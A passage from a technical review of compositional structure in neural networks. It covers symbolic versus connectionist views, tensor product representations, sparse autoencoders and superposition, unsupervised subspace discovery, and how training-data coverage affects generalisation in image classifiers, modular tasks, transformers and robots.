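The eliminative view goes back to connectionists such as David Rumelhart and James McClelland. It holds that the success of networks allows us to drop symbols from theories of thought. Symbolic theories may describe behaviour roughly, on this view, but they misrepresent the process behind it. Some of the best support comes from natural language, because much of it follows rules only in part. Soulos and colleagues give the example of "in-", which usually means "not", although "inflammable" means the same as "flammable". An eliminativist can also point out that McCoy and colleagues chose tasks that a short symbolic program could perform, so a symbolic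 description fits unsurprisingly well. Even for simple sentences, Zhang and McCoy's TPRs left much of the variation in language models' full-stop vectors unexplained.

Fodor and Pylyshyn defended the implementational view, which holds that a network can behave like a symbol system only by being one internally. This view predicts the editing results. Nobody designed GPT-OSS to have constituents, yet subtracting an adjective from one role and adding it to another changes the answer as it would in a symbolic program. The imperfect fit is not a decisive objection, since the voltages in a digital computer are not exact either. But a computer's circuits restore each signal to a clean zero or one before errors build up, and implementationalists would need to show that networks correct errors in a similar way.

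McCoy and colleagues prefer a third view, limitivism, which Smolensky proposed in 1988. It holds that networks approach symbol systems in some limit but only ever approximate them. Symbols are then a real part of the explanation, but networks do depart from them, which accounts for edits that usually work but sometimes fail. These departures might also be useful, for instance by letting a network combine strict rules with the statistical judgements that language requires.

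The weakness of limitivism is that it has little content until someone specifies the limit. McCoy and colleagues mention several candidates, including unlimited training, unlimited network size and unlimited numerical precision, but do not choose between them. Each implies a different prediction about when the fit should improve. Guo and colleagues' finding that additive structure grows stronger during training is consistent with the training limit, but it does not show that the departures would eventually disappear.

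The experiments count against the strong eliminative claim that symbolic descriptions correspond to nothing inside the network, at least for these regular tasks. They do less to distinguish between the other two views, which differ on whether the part of the vector that the formula doesn't capture affects what the network does. They also don't settle whether symbols could arise without other symbol users. The networks developed their structure through training, but language models learn from text written by people, and from far more of it than any child encounters.

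McCoy and colleagues say their most direct evidence for limitivism is that the unpacking models were more accurate with fitted vectors than with real ones. They argue that the models would not have done so well when given only the role-filler structure unless they had learned to rely on a noisy version of it in the real vectors.

As the previous section noted, the formula might instead have supplied words that the real vectors had lost. One could test this by unbinding the real vector to estimate its fillers, then building a new TPR from those estimates alone. If the unpacking model also did better with this vector than with the real one, the real one must already have contained the information. If not, the original improvement probably came from using the original sentence in the formula.

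What counts as noise also depends on the task. The unpacking model only has to repeat the sentence, whereas GPT-OSS uses its vectors to predict what comes next. The variation that the formula removes might reflect how the words affect one another's meaning, which would hinder the unpacking model but help GPT-OSS. In that case, the fitted vector would be simpler than the real one but no more accurate.

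If the fitted vectors were a cleaner version of what GPT-OSS relies on, they might also improve its performance. They barely changed its average accuracy on any task, including syllogisms, its weakest task, where it had room to improve. This is only weak evidence against McCoy and colleagues' interpretation, because the model may have represented the premises correctly and then reasoned badly from them.

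## Recovering parts that were not specified in advance

Averaging requires labels for the concepts, and DISCOVER requires a role scheme. A researcher with neither has only the vectors, which do not determine the parts. Suppose "red" adds (2, 0) to a vector and "large" adds (0, 2). An input with neither property has the vector (0, 0), one that is only red has (2, 0), one that is only large has (0, 2), and one that is both has (2, 2). These vectors can be built from the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). But the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) also work, since (2, 0) = (1, 1) + (1, −1), (0, 2) = (1, 1) − (1, −1) and (2, 2) = 2(1, 1).

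This problem is general. Suppose a vector is h = Da, where the columns of the matrix D are the directions and the list a holds their strengths. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that h also equals (DM)(M⁻¹a) for any invertible matrix M, so different directions and strengths can produce the same vector. To choose between such descriptions, a method has to assume something more about the parts.

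The most common assumption is sparsity, which means that each vector uses only a few parts. In the example, describing all four vectors takes four non-zero strengths with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) but five with (1, 1) and (1, −1), so sparsity favours the intended description. However, adding (1, 1) to the intended directions reduces the total to three, because "large and red" then has its own direction. The sparsest description can therefore include separate entries for combinations, which a compositional description is supposed to avoid.

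### Learning the roles

ROLE, a method from Soulos and colleagues, doesn't need a role scheme but keeps the other assumptions of DISCOVER. It still treats the words as fillers and the network's vector as a linearly transformed TPR. A recurrent network reads the whole input and gives each word t a weight p_tρ for each of 50 role vectors. The word's role vector is the weighted average of the 50. ROLE learns the weights, filler vectors, role vectors and linear map together by training to reproduce the vectors of the network under study.

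The weights for a word add up to 1, and training penalises the quantity

Σ_t Σ_ρ p_tρ(1 − p_tρ),

which is zero only if every word puts all its weight on one role. Another penalty discourages two words in the same input from sharing a role. ROLE therefore assumes that roles are discrete and that each holds at most one word. These penalties do not affect the network under study, whose training is already over.

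Soulos and colleagues applied ROLE to the GRU trained on the random division of SCAN, the one they used for constituent surgery. None of the usual role schemes came close to the learned roles:

| Roles | Substitution accuracy |
|---|---|
| learned, with mixtures of roles allowed | 94.8% |
| learned, with one role per word and the formula refitted | 92.4% |
| neighbouring words (Wickelroles) | 44.0% |
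| bidirectional | 10.7% |
| right-to-left | 7.0% |
| left-to-right | 6.7% |
| bag of words | 4.5% |
| position in a tree | 4.3% |

ROLE used only 16 of the 50 roles. It does not label them with meanings, so Soulos and colleagues interpreted them by hand. They wrote 47 rules that correctly predict every role in 98.7% of the commands. Role 30 belongs only to the word "and", while role 17 appears in every command with "after" and in no others. The decoder could use these two roles to determine whether a command has two halves and whether to carry them out in reverse order. Most of the other roles give a word's position within its half. For example, the last word before "after" has role 8, and the last word of the command has role 46. The last position is useful because "twice" or "thrice" always comes there.

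Some of the rules also depend on other words. In one half of a command with "and", "opposite" has role 22 if that half ends in "thrice" and role 2 otherwise. Changing "thrice" to "twice" therefore changes the part for "opposite" too, so the words do not contribute independently to the vector. Soulos and colleagues suggest that this convoluted scheme might explain why networks of this kind fail on SCAN's harder splits, but they did not test this by comparing networks that fail with networks that succeed.

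The method found much less compositional structure in four models that encode English sentences. For three of them, its learned roles reproduced the models' vectors more accurately than any hand-made scheme, but for InferSent the error was only 7% lower than with a bag of words. For Skip-thought, the bag of words was more accurate than the learned roles.

### More features than dimensions

ROLE is given the words in each input, but researchers often do not know what a network's vectors represent. A vector of 4,096 numbers may also represent more than 4,096 features. Representing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition, and it forces some of the features' directions to overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews when the features remain readable.

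One dimension can store two features if they rarely occur together. Suppose it holds the number h = a₁ − a₂, where the feature strengths a₁ and a₂ are zero or positive. If only one feature is present, the sign of h identifies it and the size of h gives its strength. A decoder that replaces negative numbers with zero can therefore recover a₁ from h and a₂ from −h. But if both features are present with strength 1, h is zero and the decoder recovers neither. Shi and colleagues report that as the features become rarer, such a decoder explains almost all of their variance, whereas a linear decoder never explains more than half.

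Sparse autoencoders are the usual tool for finding features in superposition. They compute a list of strengths a from a vector h, then reconstruct the vector:

a = σ(E(h − b)), ĥ = Da + b.

Each column of the dictionary D is the direction of one feature, and D has many more columns than h has entries. The function σ sets most of the strengths to zero, for instance by keeping only the k largest. Training adjusts E, D and b to minimise the squared difference between h and ĥ. The method needs no labels, but it assumes that features are directions and that few of them are active at once.

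These assumptions do not always give a unique answer. A list of strengths with at most k non-zero entries is the only such list that gives its vector if every set of 2k columns of D is linearly independent. If two different lists gave the same vector, their difference would have at most 2k non-zero entries and give the zero vector, which linear independence rules out. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) discusses this condition for sparse autoencoders. The dictionary (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) satisfies it for k = 1 but not for k = 2, where (2, 2) can be either twice (1, 1) or the sum of twice (1, 0) and twice (0, 1).

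Training a sparse autoencoder twice on the same vectors often produces different features. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) proved that two encoders can reconstruct the vectors equally well while activating different features, even with the same fixed dictionary. They also give conditions that make the result nearly unique. For example, features that occur together must have sufficiently distinct directions, and no two features may always occur together. If two runs disagree, at least one has failed to find the network's true features, though both could be wrong in the same way even if they agree.

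Good scores on standard tests also do not show that a sparse autoencoder has recovered the underlying parts. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several tests.

### New combinations under superposition

Concepts represented as a sum of vectors are not always linearly decodable, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that this is a particular problem under superposition. If 100 out of a million concepts are active at once, recovering them takes about 920 dimensions with a non-linear method and about 20,000 with a linear one, ignoring constant factors. Many language models have representations with around 4,096 dimensions.

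Three concepts in two dimensions illustrate how a probe can fail. Let their directions be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and suppose that two concepts are always active, each with strength 1:

| Active concepts | Vector | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | (1, 1) | training |
| 2 and 3 | (−1, 0) | training |
| 1 and 3 | (0, −1) | test |

A probe for concept 1 might place its boundary halfway between the two training vectors. Its score for a vector (x, y) is then 2x + y − 0.5, which is 2.5 when concept 1 is present and −2.5 when it is absent. For the test vector the score is −1.5, so the probe wrongly classifies concept 1 as absent. Other lines would classify all three vectors correctly, but the training data give no reason to prefer them. If the strengths can take any positive value, no line separates the vectors with concept 1 from those without it, because those without it fill a wedge narrower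 than half the plane and those with it fill the rest.

Sparse coding gets the test vector right if it knows the three directions. It searches for the strengths separately for each vector, typically by minimising

½‖h − Da‖² + λ Σ|a_i|,

where the second term favours solutions with few active concepts. For (0, −1), the sparsest exact solution without negative strengths is concepts 1 and 3 with strength 1 each. The search does not depend on which combinations occurred in training, whereas a sparse autoencoder's encoder learns from those combinations to produce its answer in a single step.

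Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on artificial vectors with 50 to 10,000 concepts, withholding certain combinations from training. The task was to decide whether one concept's strength exceeded 0.5. Sparse coding with the true directions reached about 97% accuracy on the withheld combinations for every number of concepts. When the method learned the directions from the data, it reached 92% with up to 500 concepts, against 83% for a linear probe. With more than 500, it was less accurate than the probe. Features from sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over the original vectors for any number of concepts.

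Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that learning the dictionary is the main obstacle to recovering the concepts. Because the encoder learned only from the training combinations, they tested whether it was the problem by keeping each autoencoder's dictionary and replacing the encoder with a separate search for every vector. Some searches started from zero and others from the encoder's output, but neither kind substantially improved recovery. Many of the dictionary's directions were far from the true ones, and no search can find the right concepts if their directions are missing. The same search succeeds with the true dictionary. The encoder may also be poor, but improving it alone would not help much.

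More training data did not solve the problem for autoencoders. In a test with 100 concepts, 10 of them active at once, and 47 dimensions, dictionary learning, a classical method, found nearly all the concepts from a thousand examples. The autoencoders did not match this result even with much more data. But dictionary learning also failed with thousands of concepts, so it can't readily replace them.

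The evidence from language models is weaker. On eight text-classification tasks with vectors from Gemma-2-2B, sparse coding with a learned dictionary averaged 95.8%, compared with 94.6% for a sparse autoencoder and 95.6% for a linear probe. For the smaller Pythia-70M, the figures were 92.4%, 92.2% and 92.2%. None of these tasks withheld combinations of concepts, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that no public benchmark for natural text does. The experiments therefore show that sparse coding is practical for such models, but not that it handles new combinations better.

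### What a list of features leaves out

Even a correct dictionary would be a flat list. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) notes that such a list suits an unordered set but not relations between its members. A dictionary can represent these relations with separate entries for "linguist as subject" and "linguist as object", but nothing in the list then shows that both entries involve the same word. McCoy and colleagues think language models are unlikely to store every word-role pair independently, because the number of entries would be enormous.

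Zhang and McCoy show how such entries could arise from a TPR. For a single filler f and role j, the steps behind their constructed probes also give the strength of one autoencoder feature:

a_(f, j) = f · (W⁺(h − b) u_j),

where W⁺ is the approximate inverse of the TPR's linear map, with its output arranged as a matrix, and u_j is the unbinding vector. They built one feature per filler-role pair for their subject-verb-object sentences. They then compared the result with sparse autoencoders trained in the usual way and with others trained to match the labelled pairs. In the table, each cell gives R² for the reconstruction, followed by feature quality. Quality is the probability that a feature is stronger in a sentence with the pair than in one without it, so a useless feature would score 50%.

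| Model | Trained without labels | Trained with labels | Built from a TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 0.98 / 72.5% | 0.97 / 100.0% | 0.93 / 99.8% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.99 / 92.6% | 0.99 / 97.3% | 0.97 / 100.0% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.98 / 80.8% | 0.96 / 99.4% | 0.92 / 99.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.97 / 94.1% | 1.00 / 99.8% | 0.99 / 94.9% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.98 / 94.0% | 0.99 / 99.9% | 0.98 / 99.3% |
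| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.99 / 97.9% | 0.99 / 99.5% | 0.98 / 99.9% |

The constructed features have an average R² of 0.96. This is surprisingly high for the three language models at the bottom, because the TPRs themselves had an R² only somewhat above 0.60 on those models' full-stop vectors. A likely reason is that an autoencoder starts from the vector and can give each feature any strength, whereas a TPR can only include a filler-role pair or leave it out. The high R² is therefore not additional evidence for the TPR. The quality scores are more informative because they show that the formula yields features that track the right word in the right role, but the researchers had to supply the fillers and roles. For the embedding models, the autoencoders without labels reconstructed the vectors best but had the lowest feature quality.

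The Othello probe of Lee and colleagues works the other way round, from a list of directions to the parts they might share. These parts are the square vectors, the state vectors (which they call colours) and the map that produces the binding matrix. Multiplying them out gives one direction in the model's vector space for each combination of square and state. These directions were very similar to those of the linear probes even with 56 dimensions for squares, which is too few to simply rewrite the linear probes in another form.

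The probe also found structure that nobody had specified. The main difference among the three colour vectors is between empty and occupied squares, and the next is between the current player's pieces and the opponent's. When Lee and colleagues replaced the 64 square vectors with combinations of eight row vectors and eight column vectors, accuracy remained near perfect.

This method requires more supervision than a sparse autoencoder. Training needs the correct state of all 64 squares after each move, labelled from the viewpoint of the player whose turn it is. The researcher must also decide in advance that squares are roles and colours are fillers, so the probe learns only their vectors and how to combine them.

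The Hyperdimensional Probe of Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025) also assumes the form of the structure. It uses Multiply-Add-Permute to look for pairs in language models. Each of 2,996 words gets a random vector of 4,096 entries, all 1 or −1. The target for "Denmark : krone = Mexico : peso" is

sign(denmark ⊙ krone + mexico ⊙ peso),

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Bronzini and colleagues give a language model the text without "peso" and train a separate network to predict this target from the model's vectors. They then multiply the prediction by the vector for "Mexico". Because every entry of that vector is 1 or −1, multiplying by it twice changes nothing, so the result should resemble the vector for "peso".

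Across six language models, the probe identified the missing word in 83% of analogies phrased differently from those in its training. Bronzini and colleagues broke down the failures by subject for two of the models, and the probe found no concept in 89.5% of the mathematical analogies. They also looked for the missing word among the ten strongest features of sparse autoencoders and found it 46% of the time. This comparison gave the probe an advantage, because it had a list of possible words and the pairing of each example, while the autoencoders had neither.

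The 83% does not establish that the language models bind words in this way. The probe has at least 55 million parameters and was tested on the same word pairs it was trained on, so it could have detected "Mexico" in the model's vector and supplied "peso" from its own training. Bronzini and colleagues' controls with shuffled vectors and unrelated words do not rule this out. A test with new pairs of familiar words would be more informative.

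### Finding subspaces without labels

Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, look for groups of features instead of single directions. They assume that features form groups in which only one feature can be present at a time. For instance, the previous word can't be both "the" and "a". They also assume that each group has its own subspace, at right angles to the others. Such a group resembles a concept with its values, or a role with its possible fillers.

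The method rotates the space, divides the new coordinates into blocks, and measures how far each vector is from its nearest neighbour within each block. It chooses the rotation that makes these distances small. The four coloured shapes from the first worked example, with vectors (3, 1), (3, 5), (7, 1) and (7, 5), show why this can work. The first coordinate is 3 for both red shapes and 7 for both green ones, so every vector has a neighbour at distance zero in that coordinate. The same is true of the second coordinate, which gives the shape. After a 45-degree rotation, each new coordinate mixes colour and shape, and in each one, two of the four vectors are 2.8 away from their nearest neighbour.

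The method decides how many blocks to use by starting with many small ones and merging any two that carry too much information about each other. In an artificial test with two groups of 20 features in 12 dimensions, it separated the groups almost perfectly.

Huang and Hahn then tested the method on GPT-2 Small, using five pieces of information whose role in the model was known from earlier research. They changed one piece of information in the input, copied the resulting values into one subspace at a time and measured the effect on the output. If the method has found the right subspaces, most of the effect should come from one of them. They quantified how concentrated the effect was with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all subspaces have equal effects and close to 1 if a single one is responsible. The coefficient averaged 0.71 for their method, 0.56 for subspaces built from clusters of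 autoencoder features and 0.21 for random ones. These figures are for the settings that worked best, and the autoencoder clusters did better in some individual comparisons.

In a larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the method separated two sources of knowledge. The prompts stated a falsehood, such as that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and then asked for the field of the prize. The model could answer from the prompt or from what it had learned in training. Huang and Hahn did not specify this distinction in advance, but the method found one subspace of 256 dimensions that affected only the use of learned knowledge and another of 64 that affected only the use of the prompt.

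Huang and Hahn could not interpret some of the small subspaces. The method began with blocks of at least 32 dimensions, so it may have combined several minor concepts in one subspace. The method also does not relate the contents of different subspaces. If it found one subspace for subjects and another for objects, it would not show how a noun's vector in one corresponds to the same noun's vector in the other.

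## Which combinations the training data must contain

On SCAN, Patel and colleagues raised accuracy on "jump" from near zero to near-perfect by adding verbs to the training set without increasing the number of examples. The size of a training set is therefore a poor guide to what a network can learn. At least three quantities matter: the number of examples, the number of values per concept, and the share of combinations that occur in training.

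These quantities can change separately. Suppose each of the six training cells in the earlier grid of colours and shapes holds 100 images. Increasing this to 200 images per cell doubles the training set, but it still covers six of the nine cells. If we instead add a fourth colour and a fourth shape, and keep two training cells for every value, the training set covers eight of 16 cells, so the share of combinations covered falls from 67% to 50%.

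### Three conditions on coverage

A training set has compositional support if every concept value occurs in at least one training combination. It has connected support if every training combination can be reached from every other through a chain of training combinations, each sharing a value with the next. It has pairwise coverage if every pair of values from different concepts occurs together in at least one training combination.

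The table applies the three conditions to objects that vary in size, colour and shape, with two values each, which gives eight combinations.

| Training combinations | Compositional | Connected | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| small red circle, large red circle, small red square, large red square | no (nothing is green) | yes | no |
| small red circle, large green square | yes | no | no |
| small red circle, large red circle, small green circle, small red square | yes | yes | no (for example, no green square) |
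| small red circle, large red square, large green circle, small green square | yes | yes | yes |

Without compositional support, the training data has no examples of at least one value. With a disconnected support, several rules can fit the training data equally well but give different outputs for new combinations. Suppose the correct output is a number for the colour plus a number for the shape, and the training set contains only red circles, with output 3, and green squares, with output 7. Red could be 1 and circle 2, or red could be 2 and circle 1. If green is 3 and square is 4, the first choice gives 5 for a red square and the second gives 6. More examples of the same two combinations can't determine the outputs for the other two, but adding red squares to the training set would. If red squares have output 5, the parallelogram rule gives 3 + 7 − 5 = 5 for a green circle.

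With three or more concepts, a connected support can still leave such gaps. A small red circle, a large red circle and a small green square are connected, but every red object is a circle and every green one is a square. Pairwise coverage rules this out. But with only two concepts, it would require every combination and leave no new ones to test.

### Image classifiers on partly covered grids

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained image classifiers on grids of two concepts. Each concept has n values, and each value occurs in k training combinations, so the training set covers nk of the n² cells, a fraction k/n. The earlier grid with six training cells has n = 3 and k = 2.

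Uselis and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, from scratch on five sets of artificial images. One set contained coloured digits, and the network had to name both the digit and the colour. Features such as position and background also varied but were not labelled. The researchers selected the stage of training with the highest accuracy on the test combinations themselves, which made the test generous.

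With n = 3 and k = 2, the networks were nearly perfect on the training combinations but much worse on the unseen ones. Accuracy on digits, for instance, dropped by around 78%. Usually accuracy on one of the two concepts fell much less, by between 3% and 17%. The training combinations form a connected support here, so connectedness is not enough to make a network generalise.

The next experiment increased the number of images without adding any combinations. On two of the image sets, the number rose from 7,500 to 30,000, and on two others it reached 120,000. Accuracy on unseen combinations remained 60–80% below accuracy on familiar ones.

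This result is narrow because the experiment used n = 3 and k = 1. In the grid of colours and shapes, that would mean training only on red circles, green squares and blue triangles. The support is disconnected, and a network that predicted the colour from the shape alone would make no mistakes in training. More images of the same three kinds cannot correct such a network. The experiment does not show whether four times as many images would help with k = 2.

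Accuracy on unseen combinations improved when Uselis and colleagues raised k with n fixed. It also improved when they raised n with the total number of images fixed, but in that experiment they set k to n − 1, so the share of combinations covered also rose, from 67% for three values to 90% for ten.

*Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) separates the effect of the number of values from that of the share of combinations used in training. Its robots learned to follow commands made of a verb, an adjective and a noun, always training on a third of the possible commands. They succeeded on 85.1% of the other commands when there were six verbs, six adjectives and five nouns, but on only 29% when there were four verbs, four adjectives and three nouns. More values can thus help even if the share stays the same, possibly because each word then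 occurs in more contexts. A third of the larger set is 60 commands, or ten per verb, while a third of the smaller set is 16, or four per verb.

### Three phases as coverage grows

Uselis and colleagues also trained linear probes on the networks' vectors for all combinations, including those missing from the networks' own training. They measured additive structure in the vectors by R².

| Share of combinations in training | Accuracy of linear probes | Network's accuracy on unseen combinations | Additive structure |
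|---|---|---|---|
| up to 10% | below 80% | about chance | none visible |
| 25–75% | about 100% | 60–80% | begins to appear |
| above 75% | about 100% | above 90% on most image sets | R² above 0.8 |

In the last phase, the parts for the two concepts were also nearly at right angles, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1. The R² of 0.8 is more demanding than a score for averaged vectors because it covers individual images, where any response to an unlabelled feature such as position lowers it.

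The middle phase shows again that decodable information is not enough for generalisation. A probe trained on every combination can already identify both concepts from the vectors almost perfectly, but the network's own output layer, trained on only some combinations, still makes many mistakes. A theorem in the same paper shows that two combinations per value suffice if the vectors are exactly additive. This is consistent with the experiments, because the theorem assumes additive vectors, whereas the experiments measure how much coverage a network needs to develop them.

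Pretraining reduces but does not remove the need for coverage. Classifiers trained on the vectors of large pretrained models, including CLIP, did better on unseen combinations than the networks trained from scratch, but they too improved as coverage grew. Coverage can be very low in natural data. Uselis and colleagues counted adjective-noun pairs in LAION-400M, a large collection of captioned images, and found that most possible pairs never occurred.

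### Training on tasks built from modules

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, came to what sounds like the opposite conclusion. They gave standard networks families of tasks, where each task combines up to K modules from a set of M. In the main family, each module is a matrix of weights, and the correct output for an input x is

y = Ω σ((z₁Θ₁ + … + z_MΘ_M)x).

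Here Θ_m is the matrix of module m, and z_m is its strength, which is between 0.5 and 1 if the task uses the module and zero otherwise. The function σ replaces negative numbers with zero, and Ω is a matrix shared by all tasks. The network under test is an ordinary multi-layer perceptron that receives x and a description of the task, such as the list of strengths. It learns from the correct outputs without access to the matrices.

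A network can't solve such a task by adding up the outputs of the individual modules. Suppose the network has one input and one hidden unit, Ω is 1, and two modules have weights 2 and −3. For x = 0.5, the first module alone gives 1, and the second alone gives 0 because σ sets −1.5 to 0. These outputs add up to 1, but the two modules combined give σ(−0.5) = 0.

Redhardt and colleagues withheld between 12.5% and 99% of the tasks in their main experiments and measured success on the withheld tasks by R², the share of the variation in the correct outputs that the network's answers explain. R² rose with the number of modules, the number of modules per task and the share of tasks in training. The number of training tasks a network needed to reach an R² of 0.95 grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. Transformers needed fewer training tasks than multi-layer perceptrons. A second family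 of tasks, in which an agent on a grid must satisfy a combination of preferences, gave similar results.

Larger networks did better too, provided there were enough training tasks. This was not a foregone conclusion, since a larger network also has more room to memorise. Redhardt and colleagues proved that a compact general solution exists. A multi-layer perceptron can come within an error ε of the correct output on every task in the main family with a number of neurons proportional to at most

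1/√ε + M.

The proof builds the network in two stages. One layer computes the weighted sum of the module matrices, which takes a number of neurons proportional to M. The next layers multiply this sum by x. A layer of this kind can't multiply two variable numbers directly, but it can add and subtract, and

ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²)/4,

so it is enough to approximate squares. Joining points on the curve of a² by straight lines, with ten equal segments between 0 and 1, gives an error of at most 0.0025. Twice as many segments reduce the error to a quarter, which explains the term 1/√ε.

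A table of answers for every set of three modules would grow much faster. Going from 16 to 32 modules raises the number of sets from 560 to 4,960, whereas the term M only doubles. The theorem shows that a general solution is available to the network, but not that training will find it.

### Which sets of tasks worked

Redhardt and colleagues also trained networks on different sets of tasks, each using up to three of 16 modules. Networks generalised worse if one module never occurred in training, which violates compositional support, or if the modules formed two groups that were never combined in a task, which violates connected support. In the second case, different sets of module matrices can produce identical training data, as in the earlier example with red circles and green squares, so no learning method is guaranteed to find the right answer.

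Uneven module frequencies did not hurt accuracy when every training task included at least one of a few popular modules. But accuracy fell noticeably when some modules each appeared in only about one training task, even though the support was still compositional and connected. A network can easily memorise that one task separately, without learning what the rare module contributes elsewhere.

The form of the description mattered less. The table gives R² for 16 modules, with up to three per task. The middle columns show how well a linear decoder could recover the strengths from the description and from the network's third hidden layer.

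| Description of the task | Strengths from description | Strengths from hidden layer | Success on withheld tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| list of strengths | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| the same list, rotated | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| instruction in words | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| list scrambled by an invertible network | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| list with intervals of values shuffled | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| examples of inputs and outputs | −0.23 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

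A negative R² means that the decoder did worse than always guessing the average. The last three descriptions do not present the strengths in linear form, but the networks made the strengths linearly decodable in their hidden layers. Across training sets, network sizes and descriptions, success on withheld tasks closely tracked this decodability. In networks that failed, the decoder recovered the strengths poorly from the deeper layers, even when the input listed them explicitly.

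Part of this link follows from the method. Redhardt and colleagues fitted the decoder on training tasks and tested it on withheld ones, so the decoder also had to generalise to new combinations. If a hidden layer represents new combinations in the same way as familiar ones, both the decoder and the network's later layers should work better on the new ones. They also proved that if a network solves nearly all the tasks, and different tasks have sufficiently different outputs, some decoder can recover the modules from the description. Because this theorem concerns the description and the decoder need not be linear, the evidence for linear decodability inside the network is experimental.

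Redhardt and colleagues found a similar correlation in four image generators, FLUX.1-dev and three versions of Stable Diffusion. They asked for combinations such as a panda with melons for eyes and a Hawaiian shirt, and used a vision-language model to check the pictures. Across 27 kinds of prompt, the generators succeeded more often where linear probes could identify the requested parts from late layers. Differences in decodability accounted for 49% to 76% of the variation in success, depending on the generator. But difficult prompts might lower both decodability and success for separate reasons, and nobody knows which of the combinations were new to these models.

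### What each study increased

Both studies found that networks generalise better after training on more combinations. The apparent disagreement between their titles comes mostly from different meanings of "scaling data". In the experiment where Uselis and colleagues found little benefit from more data, they added images of the same three combinations. Redhardt and colleagues scaled the data by adding new tasks. They drew fresh examples throughout training, so examples of each task were never scarce.

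The image classifiers needed more than 75% of the combinations for their best results, while networks in the other study could succeed with a small fraction. The share may be the wrong quantity to compare, because the same share can give each element a different number of partners. Ignoring the modules' strengths, 16 modules form 560 sets of three, and a tenth of these is 56 sets, in which each module occurs about ten times on average. A tenth of a ten-by-ten grid gives each value only one partner on average. This fits the results on robot commands, where the share stayed the same but larger vocabularies gave each word more partners.

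The tasks also differ in what the network has to learn. Redhardt and colleagues gave the network a description that identified the modules, so it mainly had to learn what they do together, whereas an image classifier has to discover which aspects of the pixels are colour and which are shape.

Neither study implies that training on more combinations will be enough for every kind of task. Transformers can fail completely on sequences of simple operations even after training on most of the possible sequences.

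### New sequences that compute familiar functions

Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained small transformers to apply a sequence of operations to a string of letters. In one version, each of six operations has its own random table for replacing letters. The transformers trained on 80% of the sequences of a given length, from two to six operations. They applied these sequences correctly to new strings. On the remaining sequences, transformers trained to give only the final string got 0% right at every length. Those trained to write out the string after each operation were nearly perfect.

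Writing out the steps turns a new sequence into a series of familiar operations. Without the steps, the transformer must perform several replacements internally, and the combined table for a new sequence has no simple relation to the tables the transformer has learned. This may explain the contrast with the tasks of Redhardt and colleagues, where the modules' matrices are simply added together. A network with 12 layers instead of three failed in much the same way. Pruthi and colleagues did not test whether a larger set of operations would help.

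In other versions, transformers trained only on final strings appeared to generalise well. Pruthi and colleagues trace most of this success to composition equivalence, where different sequences compute the same function. For example, sorting a string and then taking its most frequent letter gives the same result as taking that letter and then sorting it. If one order is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the model is tested on a new sequence that computes a function it was trained on. An operation that does nothing has a similar effect, because inserting it anywhere leaves the function unchanged. When Pruthi and colleagues added such an operation to the random tables, accuracy on new sequences of the lengths used in training rose from zero to near perfect.

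They then used sequences of six different string operations and varied the share of test sequences that had an equivalent in the training set. Two sequences counted as equivalent if they gave the same output for at least 1% of 1,000 random strings.

| Test sequences with an equivalent in training | 0% | 20% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.4% | 6.2% | 10.0% | 22.0% | 44.9% | 78.2% |

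The 1% threshold is deliberately low. When sequences had to agree on 95% of the strings to count as equivalent, accuracy was 84% even with a nominal overlap of zero, because many test sequences still closely resembled training sequences. The low threshold removes this resemblance, but sequences in the same group often end with the same operations, so leaving a whole group out of training may also remove those endings. The experiment with random tables avoids this problem because it used random splits and had no equivalent sequences.

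The effect may also occur in larger models. LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tests, contains several programs for each problem. Pruthi and colleagues trained the language model Llama3-8B further to predict the output of such programs. Its accuracy rose substantially if the extra training included other programs for the same problem, but only slightly otherwise. Replacing the function names with random strings did not change this. The programs also differed in length and in the libraries they used, so equivalence may not be the only cause.

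The order of operations raises a further question of coverage. An operation may be common in training but never come first. Pruthi and colleagues call this aspect of the data module coverage and measure it by comparing how often each operation occurs at each position in the test and training sets. For one position, the difference is

D = Σ p_test log(p_test / p_train),

where the sum runs over the operations. If two operations are equally common there in the test set but occur 90% and 10% of the time in training, D is 0.51. If the frequencies match, D is zero, and if an operation in the test set never occurs at that position in training, D is infinite.

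Accuracy fell steadily as the average of D over the positions grew, including for transformers that wrote out their steps. Mismatched frequencies of neighbouring operations also caused errors, but with the random tables this happened only in extreme cases. Writing out the steps therefore reduces the coverage a network needs, but its accuracy still depends on where each operation occurred in training.

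### Choosing 16 robot tasks out of 64

In robotics, covering more combinations takes more work because someone usually has to demonstrate each task. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, asked which tasks are worth demonstrating. Their simulated robot had to put one of four objects into one of four containers and then press one of four buttons, which gives 64 possible tasks. Every training set included every object, container and button. The total number of demonstrations was fixed, so training on more tasks meant fewer demonstrations of each.

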